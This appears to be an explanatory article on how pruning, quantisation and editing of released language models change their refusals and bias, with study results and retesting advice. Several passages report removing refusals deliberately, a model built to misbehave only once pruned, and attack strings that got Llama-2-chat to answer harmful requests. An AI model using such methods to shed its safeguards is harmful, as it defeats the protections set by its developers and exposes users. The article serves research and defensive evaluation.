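# Pruning and editing AI models after release: what changes, which safety properties survive, and who may do it

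## What pruning and editing do to a network, and who can do them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, and current models have billions of them. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. Whoever holds the weights can change them. Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole parts of the network, usually to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. Model editing rewrites a few chosen weights to change one fact or one behaviour. Neither method repeats the model's original training.

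People alter released models for many reasons, such as fitting one onto a phone or a cheaper server, correcting an outdated fact, undoing political censorship or removing refusals. The original developer has usually trained the model to decline harmful requests and tested it for bias and error, but those tests covered only the unaltered model. An alteration may weaken the model's safety properties, leave them unchanged or even strengthen them. Regulators have begun to ask who should be responsible for the altered model.

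### Layers and masks

A network turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the weights are in linear layers. Each one is a table of weights, the matrix W, with one row per output and one column per input. It takes a list of numbers x and returns the product Wx. Output i is the sum W_i1·x_1 + W_i2·x_2 + …, so the weight W_ij sets how strongly input j affects output i.

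A mask M, a table of the same shape as W, describes a pruning of this layer. It has a 0 for each weight to remove and a 1 for each weight to keep. Multiplying M and W entry by entry, written M ⊙ W, zeroes the chosen weights, and the pruned layer returns (M ⊙ W)x. The share of zeros is the sparsity. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) defines the aim as finding a mask and, if needed, new values for the surviving weights that keep the layer's output on some sample inputs as close as possible to the original. No efficient exact method is known, so practical methods score each weight and remove those with the lowest scores.

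In unstructured pruning, the zeros may fall anywhere in the matrix. This does the least damage at a given sparsity, but ordinary graphics processors gain little speed from scattered zeros. The 2:4 pattern requires two zeros in every four consecutive weights, which some NVIDIA chips can exploit to run faster. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, measured linear layers running about 1.6 times as fast with this pattern, and a whole model 1.24 times as fast. Structured pruning makes the network physically smaller by deleting entire components, either units (rows or columns of a matrix) or layers. The experiments in *Ghosted Layers* (2026) cut 7 or 11 layers from models with 8 billion weights.

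The part removed may also be an expert. Many recent open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 128 experts in each such layer and uses four per token. All 128 still take up memory, so little-used experts are obvious candidates for removal. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues score each expert by the average size of its contribution over the tokens the router sends to it, and delete the lowest scorers. When they removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, two very large open-weight models from China, accuracy on code generation fell by at most 2 per cent.

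### Choosing what to remove

The simplest score for a single weight is its magnitude, |W_ij|. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero and needs no data. But a small weight can matter a great deal when it multiplies a large input, and in language models above roughly 6 billion weights, a few internal features reach about 100 times the usual size. Sun and colleagues therefore proposed Wanda, which scores each weight by |W_ij| × ‖x_j‖. The second factor is the norm of input j, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over a set of sample texts (the calibration data) run through the model. Wanda compares weights only within a row of W, so that every output loses the same share of its weights.

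Suppose an output has two inputs, with weights 0.5 and 0.2, and one weight must be removed. Over the calibration data, the first input has norm 1 and the second has norm 10. Magnitude pruning compares 0.5 with 0.2 and removes the second weight. Wanda compares 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and removes the first. When only one weight is removed, its Wanda score equals the size of the resulting change in the output, measured with the same norm over the calibration data. Magnitude pruning therefore changes the output four times as much as Wanda does in this example.

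SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Suppose that in the example the first input always equaled one tenth of the second. Deleting the weight 0.5 and raising the other from 0.2 to 0.25 would then leave the output unchanged. Real inputs are rarely related so exactly, so the method calculates the best available adjustment from the matrix H = XXᵀ, which describes how the inputs X vary together over the calibration data. The error that remains after removing weight w_m and adjusting the others is w_m² divided by the m-th diagonal entry of the inverse of H. If the inputs do not vary together, this reduces to the square of the Wanda score.

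Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Accuracy in the table is the mean over seven question-answering tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Half the weights are also zero in the 2:4 columns.

| Method | Accuracy, unstructured 50% | Perplexity, unstructured 50% | Accuracy, 2:4 | Perplexity, 2:4 | Time to score the weights |
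|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 59.99 | 5.68 | 59.99 | 5.68 | – |
| Magnitude | 46.94 | 17.29 | 44.73 | 42.13 | – |
| SparseGPT | 54.94 | 7.22 | 50.60 | 11.00 | 203.1 s |
| Wanda | 54.21 | 7.26 | 48.53 | 11.53 | 0.54 s |

Larger models lose less accuracy when pruned. The 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA kept nearly all of its accuracy after Wanda set half its weights to zero (66.67 percent, against 66.97 percent before pruning). Frantar and Alistarh pruned models of 175 billion weights in under four and a half hours on one graphics processor. A small company or a hobbyist can afford that much computing, which is a large part of why pruning raises questions of governance.

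### Calibration data

Wanda and SparseGPT score a weight's importance using the inputs it receives while the network processes calibration texts. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a cleaned crawl of the web, and that has become a common default. A weight that matters only when the model writes code or declines a request may multiply only small numbers when the network processes web pages, so it gets a low score and is removed early. Behaviour absent from the calibration data therefore survives only to the extent that it shares weights with behaviour that is present.

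Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, show how much the choice of calibration texts can matter. They pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60 per cent sparsity with SparseGPT several times, changing only those texts. The model kept 0.4 per cent of its original score on writing code when they used C4, and 52.3 per cent when they used an equal mixture of general text, commonsense questions, code and mathematics. Average accuracy on commonsense questions differed by less than 3 points across the four sets of texts compared on that measure, so anyone who looked only at that average would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

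The effect depends on the pruning method and the share of weights removed. With Wanda, the same change of calibration text raised the retained code score only from 1.3 to 14.7 per cent. With SparseGPT at 30 per cent sparsity, the model kept 93 per cent of its overall ability with C4 and 98 per cent with the mixture. Pruning without calibration data does not solve the problem, since magnitude pruning at 60 per cent sparsity left the model with less than a tenth of its overall ability.

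Other studies have similar results. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), reasoning models calibrated on mathematics kept more of their mathematical ability than those calibrated on ordinary training text, but scored lower on a test of graduate-level science. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that the text used to rank experts affects which abilities survive expert pruning. In *Ghosted Layers*, replacing C4 with a set of Wikipedia articles moved average accuracy by at most 1.09 points, but both are general English text, and the tests were all commonsense questions, where Xu and colleagues also found little difference.

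A case from industry suggests that pruning can harm a model's language abilities in the same way. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, removed experts from two models for the web-hosting company Hostinger, using the company's traffic for calibration. At least 68 per cent of that text was English. When the pruned models failed to write short non-English descriptions of web domains, they mostly copied an English opening phrase from the prompt. The calibration mix may therefore be only part of the explanation.

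These experiments all measured abilities, and none counted refusals. It is still reasonable to infer that refusals are vulnerable in the same way, because a random sample of web pages contains few examples of a harmful request being refused.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, states that pruning involves no data, although its own table leaves the matter open. That is true of magnitude pruning, but Wanda and SparseGPT use 128 passages to choose which weights to keep. A regulator who asks a pruner only about training data will not learn about those passages.

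### Editing, quantisation and fine-tuning

Editing a model means choosing a target, such as an outdated fact, and computing a change to a few weights that produces the new answer. ROME, a well-known method for changing a single fact, alters one matrix in one layer. Such an edit takes little compute and is meant to change little else. The test of a good edit is its locality, or how well it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

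Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds its value. It changes nearly every weight but is meant to leave behaviour unchanged. OpenAI released gpt-oss with its expert weights at about 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so a model with 117 billion weights fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Quantisation takes little compute and is easy to combine with pruning.

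Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It can change every weight, and it can add skills and knowledge as well as remove them, though Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding them is much harder. It also takes longer than pruning. Wanda took about half a second to score the weights of LLaMA-7B, but Sun and colleagues needed much longer to repair the pruned model by fine-tuning. Training only a small add-on to the network for half a day on one processor raised accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5. Training all the surviving weights for three days on four processors raised it to 58.2, still below the original model's 60.0.

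Developers often combine these operations. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a compact Polish-language model, was made by structured pruning followed by distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Unlearning, by contrast, is the goal of removing some piece of knowledge or some skill from a model. Developers have tried to reach it by fine-tuning, editing and pruning.

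### Four kinds of safety property

"Safety" covers several things that are located in different places and break in different ways. The gpt-oss models have examples of all but one.

One safety property is a disposition to refuse. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to decline requests for illicit advice and other content that its policies prohibit. Such training changes how a model responds to a request, but it may not remove the knowledge needed to answer. If a later change to the model removes the disposition to refuse but leaves that knowledge intact, the model will answer.

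Pruning cannot give a network dangerous knowledge it never learned. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the text on which it first trained the models. Fine-tuning might add that knowledge, so OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe prompts, and trained one version on specialist biological data and another on hacking exercises. It concluded that neither version reached the level of danger it calls High.

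Fairness and reliability are levels measured by tests, and they do not depend on any single behaviour or gap in the model. On BBQ, a test of social bias, gpt-oss-120b answered 87 per cent of the ambiguous questions correctly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 78 per cent incorrectly without web access. Almost any change to the model can raise or lower these figures, and only retesting will show by how much.

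Other safeguards are outside the weights, such as filters that screen prompts and answers, staff and software that watch for misuse, and bans on offending accounts. A copy of the model doesn't include any of these, even if its weights are unchanged. OpenAI warns businesses that they may have to build extra safeguards to match those around its hosted models, and acknowledges that it can't add protections or revoke access once the weights are released.

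### How testers measure refusal and utility

Most studies of refusal send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it answers instead of refusing. The share it answers is called the attack success rate. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 100 such requests and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. It tested models under ordinary conditions and under two kinds of deliberate attack. OpenAI instead has another language model grade each reply, and reports the share that is not unsafe under its policies.

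The two measures can disagree about a damaged model. Pruning sometimes leaves a network that produces gibberish, which raises the attack success rate because it contains no refusal phrase. A grader looking for harmful content would rate the same output safe. Scores also depend heavily on which requests are tested. For non-violent illicit content, gpt-oss-120b scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's older test and 0.692 on a newer one with longer and less obvious conversations.

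Researchers therefore report utility alongside refusal. Wei and colleagues measure utility as mean accuracy on six ordinary tests of reading and reasoning. If the attack success rate rises while utility holds steady, the model has probably lost little besides its refusals. But the rate is a poor measure of danger when utility collapses too.

Utility scores can also miss damage to a model's writing. Lasby and colleagues point out that multiple-choice tests usually measure the probability that a model gives to each option, without having it write anything. Rasymas and Kvedaras compared deleting experts with merging them, which averages the surplus experts into the ones that stay. When they removed a quarter of one model's experts, the two methods scored within a point of each other on academic benchmarks. On the company's own writing tasks, however, the model kept 93.6 per cent of its quality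 after deletion and 62.5 per cent after merging.

### Who can alter what

The upstream developer, the organisation that trained the original model, can make any of these changes. If it hosts the model, it can replace the weights for every user at once. If it has published the weights, it can release a better version, but the old copies stay in circulation.

A customer who uses a model through a hosted service has no access to the weights, so they cannot prune or edit them. The customer can write prompts, connect tools and, on many services, set standing instructions that accompany every message from their own users. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count any of this as altering the model, but it can still weaken safeguards. Partly for that reason, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize the host's instructions over the customer's, and the customer's over the end user's. When a provider sells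 fine-tuning as a service, the customer supplies the examples, while the provider runs the training, holds the resulting model and can refuse the job.

Anyone who holds the weights faces no such gatekeeper and can prune, edit, quantise and fine-tune the model at will. A downstream developer is anyone who modifies a model that another organisation trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include people who only build software around a model. The European Union has its own rule on when a modifier takes over a provider's duties. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers can raise risks unintentionally. They also note that the upstream developer cannot foresee every modification, and the downstream developer may know too little about the original model to see what a change has put at risk.

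Hostinger is a downstream developer in this sense. Its researchers took one model from Alibaba and one from NVIDIA, removed a quarter or half of the experts, and tested the results on five tasks from the company's products, using 2,000 examples of each. They found that the Alibaba model wrote marketing emails as well as before with a quarter of its experts removed, but scored 25 points lower on a 100-point scale with half removed. None of the five tasks tested whether either model still refused requests that its original developer had trained it to refuse.

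## Pruning a chat model to fit a small device

Hostinger tested its pruned models on the work it wanted them to do. A developer who wants to run a chat model on a phone or a factory controller may check only that the pruned copy predicts ordinary text about as well as the original, or that it still scores well on a general benchmark, before putting it into a product. The developer is then assuming that a small loss of quality means a small change in everything else, including the caution that the model's original developer trained into it.

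### Stereotyped answers in three pruned models

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested the assumption on three chat models: Google's Gemma-2-9b, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. They pruned each model separately by magnitude, with Wanda and at random, setting 10, 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the weights to zero. Including the three originals, there were 39 versions, and each answered 12,148 questions from the bias test BBQ five times, for a total of about 2.4 million answers.

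Each question leaves out the fact needed to answer it. For example, one might describe an old man and a young man ordering a taxi by phone, then ask which of them found the phone difficult. The options are the old man (the stereotype), the young man, and "cannot be determined" (the correct answer). The main measure is the share of answers that choose the stereotype. A perfectly cautious model would score 0 per cent and random guessing about 33. To assess quality, the researchers measured perplexity on a sample of text used to train chat models. The table gives their results for Wanda.

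| Model | Stereotyped answers, original | Wanda 50% | Wanda 70% | Perplexity, original | Wanda 50% | Wanda 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

The alarming case is Mistral-7B, whose perplexity rose by only 3.5 per cent when half its weights were removed. A developer who checked only perplexity would have seen no sign of a problem. But the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28 to 52 per cent, well above what guessing would give. It rose in all five categories tested, for example from 45 to 62 per cent on age and from 28 to 59 per cent on socioeconomic status.

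In the other two models, by contrast, the share of stereotyped answers had barely changed at 50 per cent sparsity, although perplexity had risen by 28 and 47 per cent. At 70 per cent the share rose steeply, but so did perplexity, and anyone who checked it would have discarded the model. By then Gemma-2-9b chose each of the three options about a third of the time, as if guessing. Rath and Maliakkal stress that at this sparsity 47 to 59 per cent of previously unbiased questions drew at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts, but much of that figure comes from models that had largely stopped working.

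The hidden harm appeared in one of the three models, which shows that perplexity can't replace a bias test. Three models are too few to estimate how often pruned models will fail this way.

It is also hard to say which pruning method is worst. Rath and Maliakkal argue that Wanda is the most dangerous because it keeps the text fluent while bias grows. At 50 per cent sparsity, this holds for Mistral-7B, which gave stereotyped answers 52 per cent of the time after Wanda, 41 per cent after magnitude pruning and 33 per cent after random pruning. For Phi-3.5-mini, the order is reversed. Magnitude pruning pushed the share of stereotyped answers in every category to roughly the level of guessing, while Wanda left the overall share unchanged.

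These comparisons fix the number of weights removed and let quality vary. A fair comparison of methods would hold quality equal, which the study does not do. Its closest match is between two pruned versions of Mistral-7B. Magnitude pruning at 50 per cent gave a perplexity of 6.29 and 41.1 per cent stereotyped answers, while Wanda at 70 per cent gave 7.12 and 40.5 per cent. At roughly equal quality, the two methods led to about the same rate of stereotyped answers, although Wanda had removed more weights.

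Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda discards the weights that help a model withhold judgement because it is calibrated on web text. They did not test this by changing the calibration text, and their results are partly evidence against it. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini continued to withhold judgement at 50 per cent sparsity with the same calibration text. Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, still made Mistral-7B much more biased.

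None of this pruning would have helped the developer with the small device. The Gemma file took up 18.52 gigabytes both before and after pruning, because a stored zero takes up as much space as any other number. The pruned models were also no faster on the Apple computers used for the test. The developer would have needed structured pruning or quantisation to fit the model onto the device.

### How an average hides changed answers

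The original Phi-3.5-mini gave no stereotyped answers in five attempts at each of 10,393 questions. After pruning with Wanda removed half of its weights, it gave at least one stereotyped answer to about 816 of these questions, or 7.9 per cent. Its overall share of stereotyped answers still fell slightly, from 14.9 to 14.4 per cent, so other answers must have improved. Some of the change could be chance, because the models chose their words partly at random. But chance can't account for most of it, since a model with only 10 per cent of its weights removed gave stereotyped answers to just 1.1 per cent of such questions.

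Pruning can change many of a model's answers without changing the average bias. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them biased, and pruning makes 10 of the biased answers unbiased and 10 of the unbiased ones biased. The total is still 30, but 20 answers have changed. In general, if b out of n answers become biased and u become unbiased, the average changes by (b − u)/n, while the share of changed answers is (b + u)/n. A developer who sees only the average can calculate b − u but not b + u. With 30 biased answers at the start, as many as 60 answers could change without changing the average.

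Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 quantised versions of them on 13 sets of bias questions. They measured both the overall bias score and how often individual answers differed from the original model's answer to the same prompt. Where the overall score showed no statistically significant change, 21 per cent of answers still switched between biased and unbiased on a set of multi-turn conversations, and 13 to 14 per cent changed on BBQ and a word-association test.

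The 21 per cent figure is less certain because it depends on a grading model, Llama Guard, which overcounted changes on two of the other open-ended tests. BBQ and the word-association test need no grader because the model picks from fixed options. Overall scores also change sometimes, with about 11 per cent of the comparisons remaining significant after correction for the large number of tests.

Most of the switching happened where the original model was uncertain, which Hua and colleagues measured by how evenly it spread its probability over the options. The most uncertain answers changed 10 to 20 per cent of the time on most tests, and the most confident ones usually less than 2 per cent. The switching may therefore be less serious than it first appears. The experiment always took the model's most likely answer, so a small shift in probability from 51–49 to 49–51 could change the result.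 Users of a product that samples its answers would have seen a mixture of both answers before and after the shift.

An average over groups would be falsely reassuring, because it would hide a rise in bias about some groups behind a fall in bias about others. Averaged over all models, BBQ answers about short people became 1.1 per cent less biased and answers about men 1.6 per cent more biased. Across the quantised versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, answers about short people became 10.3 per cent less biased and answers about men 7 per cent more biased.

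### Lost refusals

Refusals can be counted the same way. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to six chat models and to compressed versions of each. They used magnitude pruning at only 10 and 20 per cent sparsity, and storage at 8 and 4 bits per weight. They report how many prompts changed between refusal and compliance, and how many of those changes were lost refusals. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the refusals gained. Each cell below shows refusals lost, then refusals gained.

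| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 / 10 | 5 / 16 | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 / 4 | 10 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 / 2 | 9 / 9 | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 |

Phi-3.5-mini at 10 per cent pruning matches the invented example above almost exactly. It lost nine refusals and gained nine, so its refusal rate stayed the same although 18 responses changed. Nine of the twelve pruned versions refused at least as many prompts as their originals. Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically degrades safeguards, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The lost refusals still matter, because newly refusing one harmful request does not prevent the harm from answering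 another.

The researchers also describe the loss under pruning as abrupt, whereas they say quantisation error usually builds up smoothly. Llama-3.1-8B lost one refusal at 10 per cent sparsity and four at 20, while Qwen-2.5-7B lost two and then seven. But these increases amount to three and five prompts, and two levels of pruning are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady decline. Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini had already lost nearly as many refusals at 10 per cent as they had at 20.

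Differences between models are easier to see. At 20 per cent pruning, Gemma-2-2B lost two refusals and Llama-3.2-1B lost fourteen. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the effects of pruning better. The two Llama models fit that pattern, but Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B don't. Hua and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from size in models with between half a billion and 14 billion weights.

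All these counts are rough because the detector searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and single words such as "illegal" or "harmful" in replies cut off after 64 tokens. A reply that gave the requested help but warned that the activity was illegal would count as a refusal. A slight change in wording could therefore change a reply's classification.

Deleting layers does make a model smaller, but it can reduce refusals much more. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) covers small models from several families. Before pruning, these refused between 66 and 97 per cent of unsafe prompts. After the researchers removed layers, the models refused between 29 and 51 per cent. The researchers, too, used a phrase detector, but they checked it against 240 replies that one of them had labelled by hand, and it matched the labels on 92 per cent.

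Developers usually retrain a model after removing layers, and the text they choose affects which behaviours return. The original Qwen model in this study was overcautious, refusing 51 per cent of harmless prompts as well as 97 per cent of unsafe ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety examples restored both kinds of refusal, even with only a million tokens of text. A version retrained without safety examples refused 6 per cent of harmless prompts and 50 per cent of unsafe ones, so it would have seemed an improvement to a developer who tested only harmless prompts.

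### When quantisation leaves quality intact

Quantisation is the other practical way to fit a model onto a small device, and many developers check it the same way. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) searched for quantised models that pass a quality check but fail a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models, none much larger than 7 billion weights. A combination counted as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points.

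Nine combinations met that definition. Seven were among the eleven versions made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantisation methods that use calibration text. In the worst case, Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the quality score, which measures how closely answers resemble reference answers, rose by 8.5 points, and refusals fell by 68 points. In a different family of formats, refusals never changed by more than 3 points at roughly 5 bits or more.

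Kadadekar also paired each quality score with each safety score and checked whether the two rose and fell together as compression increased. Each of the 36 pairs was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Since each correlation is calculated from only a handful of formats, some of those signs are probably due to chance. The nine hidden dangers are better evidence, although the size of the losses depends on the grader. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change under GPTQ was 51 points instead of 68.

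Safety tests can also give conflicting results for the same compressed model. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, quantised Qwen3-4B and ran it on several tests of up to 300 prompts each. Plain rounding to 4 bits raised the share of deceptive requests the model complied with from 43 to 54 per cent. Compliance with openly harmful requests rose only from 15 to 19 per cent, and accuracy on a test of common misconceptions hardly changed. AWQ, which also stores weights at 4 bits, lowered compliance with harmful requests to 11 per cent. The two changes in compliance with harmful requests amount to 13 and 11 prompts, so they may be noise, but the rise for deceptive requests amounts to 33 prompts and is harder to dismiss.

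A smaller model in the same study, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to do far worse under 4-bit rounding, as its compliance with harmful requests rose from 57 to 78 per cent. But the share of its replies that were repetitive loops also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent, so many of the replies counted as compliant may have been useless to anyone who wanted help.

A larger model can keep refusing harmful requests under much harsher compression. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, down to about 1.1 bits per weight. Every quantised version refused about 98 per cent of harmful requests and answered about 97 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous multiple-choice questions correctly. But when asked open-ended questions in eight languages, the same versions included an unprompted stereotype in roughly a quarter of their answers. According to an independent grading model,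 the rate was 24 per cent at the mildest compression it scored and 27 per cent at the most severe. Ferrara treats the effect of compression on this rate as unproven. The firmer finding is that the multiple-choice questions did not detect a bias present at every compression level.

### Pruning and quantisation compared

The idea that compression does uneven damage is older than chat models. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied networks that sort photographs into categories, and trained 30 of them at each level of pruning to separate real effects from chance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removing half the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7 to 75.9 per cent. But in 170 categories, accuracy shifted significantly more or less than average. The pictures most affected tended to be difficult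 ones that had wrong labels, showed several objects or belonged to categories that are hard to tell apart.

Later work on language models supports the earlier observations that a steady average can hide many changed answers and that the changes are concentrated where the original model was least sure. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that in language models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, the effect of compression differed between fairness, toxicity, robustness and other aspects of trustworthiness. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, by Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, found similarly mixed effects across 13 benchmarks. Quantisation could make models less toxic and left the sentiment of their text roughly unchanged, but according to Ferrara, strong quantisation slightly increased stereotyping.

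Hooker and colleagues also recommended quantisation over pruning for sensitive uses, because 90 per cent pruning disturbed 637 categories and 8-bit storage disturbed 119. But the networks in that comparison differ greatly in overall accuracy. Networks with 30 per cent of their weights pruned matched the 8-bit networks' accuracy of 76.46 per cent and had only 68 disturbed categories, although the pruning took place during training and the quantisation afterwards.

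Rath and Maliakkal claim that pruning language models poses a much greater risk than quantising them. They compare their own finding, that 47 to 59 per cent of questions became newly biased, with the 21 per cent of answers that switched in the quantisation study. But the first figure counts previously unbiased questions that drew a stereotype at least once in five attempts from a badly damaged model, while the second counts switches in both directions on a different test. A better comparison comes from a separate quantisation study by the same two researchers, cited by Ferrara, in which storage at 3 bits led to stereotyped answers on 6 to 21 per cent of previously unbiased BBQ questions. Pruning with Wanda at 50 per cent sparsity did so on 1 to 41 per cent, depending on the model. The ranges overlap, but unlike quantisation, this kind of pruning did not make the model smaller.

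Li and colleagues used the same prompts and refusal detector throughout, so their refusal counts can be compared across methods. Over all six models, or 600 prompts, quantisation to 8 bits lost 19 refusals and 10 per cent pruning lost 28. Quantisation to 4 bits lost 34 and 20 per cent pruning lost 44. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space the weights take up, and going to 4 cuts it by about three quarters. On this evidence, quantisation is the better choice for a developer who has to save memory.

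Of the options tested, 8-bit storage looks like the safest place to start. Hua and colleagues found significant changes in overall bias scores in about 2 per cent of cases at 8 bits, compared with 9 to 13 per cent for four 4-bit methods. Even at 8 bits, though, Phi-3.5-mini lost eight refusals in a hundred.

### What to retest after pruning

Testing should cover the exact file that will go onto the device, running on the device's hardware and software. Ferrara points out that identical files can run at different precision depending on the program that runs them. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone can build a model that behaves well until a user prunes it, so tests of the original do not establish that the pruned copy will behave well.

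The developer should give the original model and the pruned copy the same prompts, compare their answers one by one, and count the changes in each direction separately. If the model samples its answers, a second run of the original shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

A test of refusals should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model that refuses everything will look safe. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, because scoring them by word lists misjudges warnings and gibberish. A hundred harmful prompts are too few for much confidence. If a pruned model loses none of its refusals in n independent trials, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is 3 per cent after 100 prompts and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

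Developers should break bias scores down by group and test with more than multiple-choice questions. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara recommends that any test used as a certificate include sustained open-ended writing in more than one language. A developer whose customers write in Polish should test in Polish, whatever language the original developer used.

Li and colleagues advise measuring safety after every change, so that a developer who prunes, retrains and then quantises can tell which step made the model less safe and undo it. Kadadekar recommends running safety tests alongside quality tests, because testing safety only when quality scores look suspicious would miss unsafe models whose quality scores look normal. The same study describes a warning sign that takes little work to check: a model that starts to open its refusals in new and more varied ways has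 often begun to refuse less. A score built from such changes flagged all ten of the study's worst or nearly worst cases, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same models and recommends recalibrating it before using it on others.

If the pruned copy fails, the developer can remove fewer weights, switch to 8-bit storage, or retrain with examples of refusals. Another option is a pruning method designed to limit the harm, such as *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), which produced fewer unsafe replies than ordinary SparseGPT in three model families. If the original developer tried to make the model unlearn hazardous knowledge, the retest should also check whether that knowledge has returned, since quantisation can bring it back.

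## The experiment that traced Llama 2's refusals to 3 per cent of its weights

A developer who prunes a model to save memory loses refusals by accident, but researchers can also prune deliberately to find out which weights refusals depend on. If they delete a chosen set of weights and the model stops refusing but still does its other work, those weights mattered to refusal in particular. Wei and colleagues, a Princeton-based group, ran this test in 2024 on the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had released the year before. Those models are now several generations old, but researchers still cite the result when they discuss why safety training is easy to undo.

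### Separating refusal from ability

A model that refuses to explain how to commit a fraud has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is a crime and compose a reply. Much of this is the same in any conversation, so the weights that matter most for refusing include many that the model needs for everything it does. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusals without any further selection, the 7B model stopped refusing, but it also stopped working. Its mean accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Three of the tests offer two possible answers and three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375.

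They therefore estimated each weight's importance twice, once for refusing harmful requests and once for following ordinary instructions, and looked for weights that mattered only for refusing. They used 420 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, to locate the weights and kept another 100 for testing, so the result does not depend on the particular requests used in the search. Both sets come from the same list, though, and resemble each other.

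The researchers repeated the search using ranks instead of single weights. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple matrices, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output. The matrix's rank is the number of these simple matrices needed to build it, up to 4,096 in the 7B model. Removing one of them changes many weights slightly instead of setting a few to zero.

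### What the models lost

Before any removal, the models answered none of the 100 test requests in ordinary use. The table gives four of the results after removal. The attack strings are character sequences, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request to get past a refusal.

| Model | Weights removed | Answered, plain request | Answered, with attack string | Accuracy on ordinary tests |
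|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |
| 13B | 0.93% | 16% | 92% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 2.15% | 98% | 97% | 0.53 |

The main result, in the second row, is that the 7B model answered 92 of 100 harmful requests after losing less than 3 per cent of its weights. Wei and colleagues describe the loss of utility as mild, which slightly understates it. Accuracy fell by 0.07, and since guessing scores about 0.375, the model still worked but lost roughly a third of its margin over chance.

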